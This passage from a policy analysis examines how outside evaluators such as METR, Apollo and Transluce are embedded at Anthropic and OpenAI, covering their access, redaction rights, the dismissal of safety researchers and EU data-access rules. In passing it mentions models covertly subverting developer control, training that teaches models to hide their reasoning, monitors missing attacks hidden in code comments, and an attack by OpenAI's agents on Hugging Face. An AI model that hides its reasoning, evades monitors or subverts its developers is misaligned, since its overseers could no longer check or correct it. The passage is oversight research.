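| METR at Anthropic | Six | Ongoing | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some researchers | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
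| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Unspecified | First of two planned assessments | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
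| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Unspecified | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging training runs |

Each of OpenAI's evaluators has a defined task and receives the materials that OpenAI considers necessary for it. METR would set its own priorities within its chosen training run, but it would need a new agreement to follow a lead into a different run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and will report publicly what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, information that readers of METR's earlier reviews did not have. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The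 committee will also receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although some of the worst risks may arise from those models.

#### Talking to staff

Rules about evaluators' conversations with employees have drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots".

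Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so someone with a serious concern might well decide to say nothing. The rule also lets OpenAI choose who answers Apollo's questions, which embedding is meant to prevent.

Under a separate restriction, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is sensible, since an offhand remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

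OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

#### Goodfire's role

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an adviser who helps fix a system is poorly placed to judge it impartially afterwards.

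### Which pledges companies have kept

| Pledge | What it promised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Partnership with independent auditors or evaluators | Anthropic has kept it, and OpenAI plausibly has |
| Amodei's pledge for Anthropic | Ongoing, employee-like access for a team of evaluators | Largely kept so far |
| Altman's pledge for OpenAI | Employee-like access for independent evaluators | Not kept |

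Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and takes this as a sign that it is retreating to the weaker Accord commitments. He still welcomes the agreements because no one forced OpenAI to sign them and it picked credible partners.

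After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

Anthropic's pledge is harder to judge because it was for a permanent arrangement, and METR's team has been inside the company for less than two months. OpenAI is ahead on one of the open letter's conditions because it brought in four organisations at once. GovAI recommended continuous assessment, which neither a six-week nor a four-month period provides.

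### Whether access is evidence

Some critics think the argument over laptops and Slack misses a more basic problem. Twelve days after the September pledges, the Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asked how to ensure that the results of outside evaluations are useful. Fully defending the claim in its title requires four premises, and other writers have argued for and against each.

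#### Access has to lead to a finding

An evaluator with access to every file still needs to know which ones matter and have time to read them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the Anthropic deal that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR does not have enough staff for the job.

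Supporters of embedding accept the premise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Supporters reply that access is necessary but not sufficient. METR's May review supports them, because METR could tell that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but had to look elsewhere for better evidence. The premise is therefore a reason to give evaluators more people and time, not to keep them out.

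#### The finding has to settle a testable claim

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the accounting rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Companies do not usually make structured claims about safety that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or has only taught it to do well on tests.

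Apollo proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to disprove them. Its work at OpenAI follows this plan. It will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' control, and that "strong evaluations and red teaming", where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.

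This makes an assessment easier to follow and harder to manipulate, but it doesn't provide the missing methods. The claim about strong evaluations depends on what counts as strong, which experts have not agreed on. Evaluators may develop better methods once they have seen how companies work. Other researchers can build on those methods only if the evaluators publish enough detail. Cotra's central worry is that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements.

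#### Other people have to be able to check it

Readers can't treat records as evidence until they can see them, even if the records convinced an evaluator. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, acknowledged this in a 4 December letter to a parliamentary committee, accepting that the redactions in METR's November report make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

An evaluator can reduce the problem by saying how far its conclusions depend on hidden evidence. A second evaluator would help more. If two organisations with separate funding examined the same records and independently reached the same conclusion, the public would have better reason to believe it without seeing the records. But the four evaluators in OpenAI's programme mostly have different tasks, so if one made a mistake, the others could easily miss it.

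#### The evaluator has to be free to report it

Gyges does not think METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

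METR's record partly answers the concern that it could be captured by the companies it evaluates. It publicly told Anthropic that a risk report did not support its own conclusion, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But published criticism can't show what an evaluator chose to leave out, and METR has admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims about companies in its spring pilot. Its criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances, since its need for good relations with companies would tend to suppress criticism.

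Together, the premises support the conclusion that a company should get no credit for safety merely because evaluators work in its office, but they do not show that evaluators would learn as much from outside.

Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedding to banking, where regulators place supervisors inside large banks. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR's main protection is publicity. Companies could leave the spring pilot without anyone noticing, but Anthropic has publicly announced METR's presence and would have to explain the team's departure.

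## Trade secrets and the right to redact

External evaluators who work inside Anthropic or OpenAI can read far more than they can publish. Their agreements give the company a redaction right, the power to have information removed from what they publish. The effect of such a right depends on the permitted grounds for redaction, who decides whether a passage meets them, whether evaluators can tell readers that something is missing and whether it mattered, and whether evaluators can appeal.

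A redaction right differs from an accuracy check and from a veto. Suppose an evaluator writes that a company's monitoring software missed 40% of staged attacks, mostly those hidden in code comments. An accuracy check lets the company argue that the true figure is 30%, but the evaluator decides whether to change it. A redaction right lets the company remove the words about code comments, even though they are true, because an attacker could use them. A veto lets the company block the whole report. A broad redaction right can come close to a veto, because if the company also removes the 40% figure, readers learn only that the monitor has some weaknesses.

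### What each agreement allows

Anthropic's usage-data pilot combined an accuracy check with a right to remove confidential information. The terms for evaluators have varied more.

| Work | What the company could remove | Control over conclusions | What the evaluator could say about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Confidential information | METR, by informal understanding | Whether the cuts in Anthropic's own report were justified and important |
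| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Any part of the review | METR, but Anthropic could veto publication | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | METR | Whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, since November 2026 | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable | How cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

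The October 2026 review had the harshest written terms. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and that they expect different terms in future.

The November terms protected METR's conclusions but gave Anthropic very broad grounds for redaction, since almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. They were still better for readers than the terms of METR's spring report on four companies, which excluded non-public information unless the company approved it, because METR can report a redaction, but readers are unlikely to notice information left out for lack of approval.

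Apollo's protection against cuts to unfavourable findings is limited because a fact can be both unfavourable and confidential, as the details of a failing monitor could be. Apollo's right to describe how redactions affected its work is probably more valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, and according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

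Appeals are the least developed part. METR's summary of its redaction terms for November mentions no outside body that could overrule Anthropic. OpenAI includes dispute resolution in its protocols for embedded assessments, and Transluce can take a disagreement as far as the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

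#### Statements by employees

Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof before it can publish what an employee has said. METR's 2025 review gives some idea of how reliable a company's formal statements are.

In that review, Anthropic formally answered METR's checklist of assumptions, and METR wanted to check the answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the official answers.

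Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A formal statement can therefore be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead, and the same could be true of OpenAI's attestations.

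### Cuts that changed little

Some redactions do readers almost no harm. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of the company's assurance checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. METR's Lucas Sato listed these cuts in an online discussion and said none had affected the conclusions.

In August 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic planned to make to its sabotage report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced secrecy and transparency, and whether they mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

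The cuts covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR thought publishing these details would have had little benefit or done harm. But it asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted argument, about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The final report states that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing power.

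Anthropic also marked every redaction in the text. Readers had to trust METR's assurance that the redacted material was unimportant, but METR's verdict didn't depend heavily on that material.

### Evidence missing from the public version

A company can also leave evidence out of a report without marking the omission, so a report with no redactions can omit more than one with many. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

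The October 2026 review shows that such material can change an expert's opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

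Anthropic let METR publish this criticism without using its veto or removing anything from the review, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But a review without redactions can still leave out important evidence, because a reviewer who knows which examples are confidential will not put them in the draft. Readers learned that the confidential examples counted against Anthropic's monitoring, but not what had gone wrong in them.

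### The November 2026 assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a much harder test, because the most useful evidence was also some of the company's most valuable information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

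METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

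#### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of that score before and after October 2025:

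acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 / growth per year before

For example, if the score had grown by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. The table shows the main results that Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
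| Same scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speed | About 12 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also thought that most of the other ways of analysing the scores fitted the data about equally well.

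The staff estimate came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It also measures something different, since someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and the effects add up, AI would account for a rise of about 80% and other causes for about 20%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but much less sure about the 80%. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

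#### Two versions of Anthropic's own figure

Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version of the same report was less definite. Brinsa says Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

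The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when its progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

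Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and the company suspected that its estimate was too high. But it left out what would have worried readers most in the private assessment, which was how close the figure was to two. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for that omission, because knowing this would not help a rival build a better model. The public found out only because METR had seen both versions and could report the difference.

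#### What readers can't check

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

Redaction makes some findings harder to check than others. Readers can examine the published benchmark analysis and see how much the estimated pace depends on METR's choices. They are less able to judge the 80% figure because, as Brinsa notes, some of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes is hidden. This affects the second condition of Anthropic's threshold more than the first.

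Redaction makes forecasts the hardest findings to check. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported no clear bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers have to accept or reject the conclusion largely on METR's authority.

Mowshowitz also infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. That may be right, since METR found the hidden evidence more informative, but informative evidence can also narrow an estimate without raising it. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

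### The case for secrecy

Anthropic said its November cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the cuts would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and rivals could use them to speed up their research.

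This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. If Anthropic found a better way to train models and METR published it, rivals could copy it, and everyone would have less time to make the next generation of models safe. An analysis of bottlenecks could be nearly as useful to them, because it might show where extra money would speed up research most.

But Anthropic would want to protect the same secrets if it cared only about profit, so readers can't conclude from the safety argument that it redacted only what was necessary. The argument is also stronger for withholding how a company sped up its research, which is useful to a rival, than for withholding the size of the speedup, which is much less useful.

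The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to redact, where it applies. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors. Descriptions of attacks that its monitoring missed would be an obvious example. A company could reasonably redact the method of attack, but it would have less reason to redact how often such attacks succeed.

Some internal records also contain legal advice. In the US, a company that shows such advice to an outsider can lose legal privilege, which normally keeps communications with lawyers out of court. This is a good reason to withhold a lawyer's memo about an accident from an evaluator, but it doesn't justify hiding the accident, because privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts.

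Publication could also discourage companies from looking for problems. METR has acknowledged this danger, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The danger is smaller when an evaluator can look for problems itself, because the company then can't stay ignorant just by running fewer tests.

#### Leaks from evaluators

Every evaluator who knows a secret could leak it, even if nothing is published. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating it can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions, partly because a denial can also reveal something. If a researcher denies having access to three companies' models but won't comment on a fourth, the listener can guess that the researcher has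 access to the fourth company's models.

Attackers have targeted METR despite these precautions. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

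The incidents are a reason to limit what evaluators store and how many people can read it, but not much of a reason to redact reports, because removing a paragraph from a publication leaves the evidence on the evaluator's computers.

Under METR's policy, staff should also not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. For example, they can point out that a company's published safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but they should not say that no company is close to a particular ability, except in official communication. The public therefore learns what METR finds inside companies almost entirely from its official reports, which makes each cut to those reports a greater loss.

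### Why readers need the evidence

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator such as METR is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. The November assessment involved many such questions. The METR team was not unanimous about the pace, so other experts might well have disagreed with the majority if they had seen the same evidence.

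Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence and not just verdicts:

- Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less from faster progress.
- Other people could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they assess.

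The first reason partly reverses Anthropic's argument about rivals. A competitor that copies a method for training models faster may increase the danger, but one that copies a better way to monitor AI agents should reduce it. A company that wants its rivals to be safe therefore has good reason to publish its monitoring methods, except for details that would help someone evade them.

METR came closer to this ideal when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Its August report described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as Cotra could. An investigation of a single incident is probably easier to publish than a study of a company's best research methods, so the same openness may not have been possible in November.

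Defenders of the November arrangement can reply that the public would otherwise have learned less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. That seems right about the report as a whole, which told the public things that Anthropic had not. But it doesn't justify each cut, because nobody independent has publicly judged whether Anthropic could have allowed a little more.

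### Ways to reveal more

Companies could replace many secret numbers with ranges. For example, a company could say that its training compute had grown by a factor of two to four in a year. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was in effect a range from one to two, but Anthropic's estimate was right at the upper edge. An evaluator could guard against this by fixing the boundaries before seeing the figures, or by requiring the company to say when an estimate falls near a threshold. Ranges don't work for methods, because a company can't safely publish part of a training technique.

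Delayed release suits methods better. A method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, so the agreement could set a date on which each redaction expires unless the company gives a new reason to keep it. If research is moving twice as fast as before, secrets should lose their value sooner, and the delays could be shorter. The redacted evidence would come out too late to influence the decisions it was about, but readers could still check whether the evaluator had judged it well.

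A second cleared person or organisation could review the unredacted report before publication and say publicly whether the conclusions followed from the evidence and whether the redactions were justified. In a small precedent from 2025, METR got permission to talk to Apollo about an early version of Opus 4 that Apollo had tested.

METR has also proposed that companies share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress obtain the full November report. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but one or two people could do the reading in a secure room at the company without taking documents away.

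The easiest remedy is to publish a table of what was cut, which METR has shown is possible. The most useful table would list the subject of each cut, the company's reason for it, how much the evidence mattered, and whether that evidence made the evaluator more or less worried. If a company removed eight pieces of evidence and all eight had made the evaluator more worried, readers would have reason to be suspicious without learning any secrets.

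An evaluator can also publish two versions of its review, one from before the company's response and one from after, as METR began doing in 2026. METR (2026) published both versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix that lists the differences.

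## Who decides who gets access

Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's November report. Before that it had decided to let METR in, and it can end the arrangement when it likes. "Granting access" is a convenient name for all of this, but it covers five separate decisions:

- who may ask
- which questions they may ask
- what they get back
- who pays
- who hears a complaint

A company can make all five decisions itself, delegate some of them to an independent intermediary, or follow the decisions of a regulator. For some research, a law or a binding promise could also let people proceed without asking for permission. The table compares these four options.

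| Decision | Company | Intermediary | Regulator | Researcher by right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Partners the company picks | Anyone who meets the intermediary's criteria | Researchers the regulator has vetted | Anyone acting in good faith |
| Which questions | Those the company accepts | Those the intermediary approves | Those the law covers | Anything a user can test |
| What comes back | What the company's reviewers release | What the intermediary's checkers release | Data the regulator orders the company to provide | Whatever the researcher finds |
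| Who pays | Often the company | Somebody has to fund the intermediary | Researchers fund their own studies | The researcher |
| Who hears a complaint | Usually nobody outside the company | The intermediary | The regulator, then the courts | The courts, or an appeals process |

Real arrangements split control among different kinds of organization. In OpenSAFELY, the English health-records service, companies hold the data, a public body approves the projects, and university staff check the results.

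### Companies as gatekeepers

The fullest survey of company programmes, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), is now more than two years old. It was written with support from the Mozilla Foundation and examined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Some of these companies gave researchers free or discounted use of their APIs, and some invited experts to test models before release, mostly on risks the company already cared about. Because the companies chose the participants, they could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less.

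Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. The paper bases this on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, and it also offers an innocent explanation: companies had many applications and few people to read them. Figures on who applied and who got in would settle whether connections helped, but only the companies have them.

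Recent arrangements also favour people the company knows. Anthropic chose its pilot partners partly because it already trusted them. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies, including a test of training meant to prevent scheming, before OpenAI brought it in as an embedded evaluator. One of Apollo's founding members had since taken a job at OpenAI. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since its protocols for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

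A company can fairly require that researchers be trustworthy if they will see confidential information. Choosing partners for fit is more dangerous because it also determines which questions researchers study. Suppose 40 groups apply to study a chatbot, 10 of them because they suspect it harms people, and the company picks four from the other 30. Even if the company didn't change a word of the four papers, the public would still learn almost nothing about harm.

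Readers can't detect this from the papers alone. They would need to know who applied, what each group wanted to study and why the company refused some of them. A company could publish that information without revealing any conversations or trade secrets. It could also screen applicants for competence and security, then choose by lottery among those who pass.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Companies also decide which employees may speak to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation.

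OpenAI has explained the firings only briefly and has not made the details public. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

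The researchers gave a more specific account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
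- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior people at OpenAI supported this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site.

OpenAI and Korbak could both be describing the same events accurately, because an employee can break a rule on sensitive information through the way they talk to an evaluator. But OpenAI says the rules were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies during it. Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement without seeing the policies and the messages. Neither account of Wang's case involves an evaluator, although Wang suspects that working closely with outside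 safety groups puts employees at risk.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, the way it handled them could make evaluators' work harder. Engineers who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell evaluators as little as possible. The letter asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also raised the concern that the company would use the dismissals to justify dropping METR or narrowing what outside auditors could do.

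OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four organisations it signed agreements with in November. It also wrote down some rules, including the one that lets Apollo talk freely only to approved employees. Those employees now know they may talk to Apollo, and everyone else has a reason to avoid it. Nothing public shows that the dismissals led to these rules, and OpenAI might have wanted them anyway.

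The law only partly protects such employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who wants legal protection would have to take a concern to the government or a manager, even if METR's staff worked in the same building.

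### An independent intermediary

Harrington and Vermeulen addressed seven of their eight recommendations to companies. These included subsidised API access, a proper appeals process for researchers whose accounts are suspended, and stable model versions. In the eighth, they asked policymakers to create an "independently mediated structured researcher access program". They saw their most ambitious proposals as long-term goals that would probably need legislation.

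The reason for going to policymakers is that a company can't be a neutral judge of who deserves to study it, however much it improves its own programme. An outside body could publish its criteria, take applications from both critics and supporters of the company, and explain its refusals. It could also read enough of the private data to check an answer or judge whether a redaction was necessary.

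No such programme for AI companies appears to exist yet. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers shared nothing about trends in usage, but since August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have begun publishing regular reports on them. Outside organisations have also taken on parts of an intermediary's job. In Google's encrypted test of a Gemini model, for example, OpenMined supplied the software and MLCommons supplied the secret prompts. But Google decided whether to hold the test and which model to offer, and nobody could have applied to an independent body to run a different test.

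Social Science One, an intermediary between Facebook and researchers, helped choose who would use Facebook's data, but it had no way of knowing that Facebook had left about half of its US users out of that data. This suggests that a new intermediary would need people with permission to inspect the original records, because one that handles only applications can't vouch for what the company sends back.

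The intermediary also needs some power over the company. If participation is voluntary, a company can leave after the first embarrassing study, so the intermediary has a reason to avoid approving one. METR described the same pressure in its spring pilot, but here it falls on the intermediary. Company funding would increase that pressure. Charging researchers, as SafeInsights' partners do, would exclude people with small budgets, so the remaining options are public money or a compulsory levy. Mozilla was probably right that the full version requires a law.

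Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts belong to genuine researchers. Companies would then not suspend those accounts for asking dangerous questions. A company would hand over only this one decision, and the burden on it would be very small.

### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, a public authority can already order a company to give researchers data. The act's strictest rules cover services that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify.

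*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two routes that Article 40 of the Act gives researchers. In the first, they apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. This route is little use for studying chatbots, because hardly any conversations are public. The second route, vetted access, covers data that the company does not make public.

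Vetted access existed only on paper until the Commission adopted detailed rules, called a delegated act, on 2 July 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* reports that the rules were meant to guarantee "unprecedented" access to internal data. They took effect on 29 October 2025. A request goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** The researcher describes the project and the data it needs. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one where the company is established makes the decision. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which passes the application on with an initial assessment.
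2. **Vetting.** The coordinator checks the researcher against a list of conditions. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must belong to a research organisation, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them, and publish their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure.
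3. **Reasoned request.** If the application passes, the coordinator sends the company a formal demand for the data. The coordinator has 80 working days from the application to do this or explain why not.
4. **Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on two grounds: it does not have the data, or sharing them would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide, and mediation may follow.
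5. **Access.** The researcher receives the data under conditions the coordinator has set, for example inside a secure room. A legal guide on Mondaq notes that the Irish regulator monitors whether researchers keep to the terms and can withdraw access at any time.

Under this arrangement, the company no longer chooses the researchers and can't refuse a study because the findings might be unflattering. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic promised partners that it wouldn't refuse studies for that reason, but it made no promise about who chooses the researchers.

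The company keeps one large advantage because it knows what data it has. The delegated act tells companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that the catalogues need not be complete. Researchers may request unlisted data, but they have to guess that the data exist. If a company replies that it doesn't have the data or can't safely share them, neither the researcher nor the coordinator has much chance to verify this.

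The conditions also exclude journalists, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the legal definition of a research organisation may leave out groups that combine research with advocacy. Those groups often do the research on social harms that companies have least reason to welcome.

#### ChatGPT's designation

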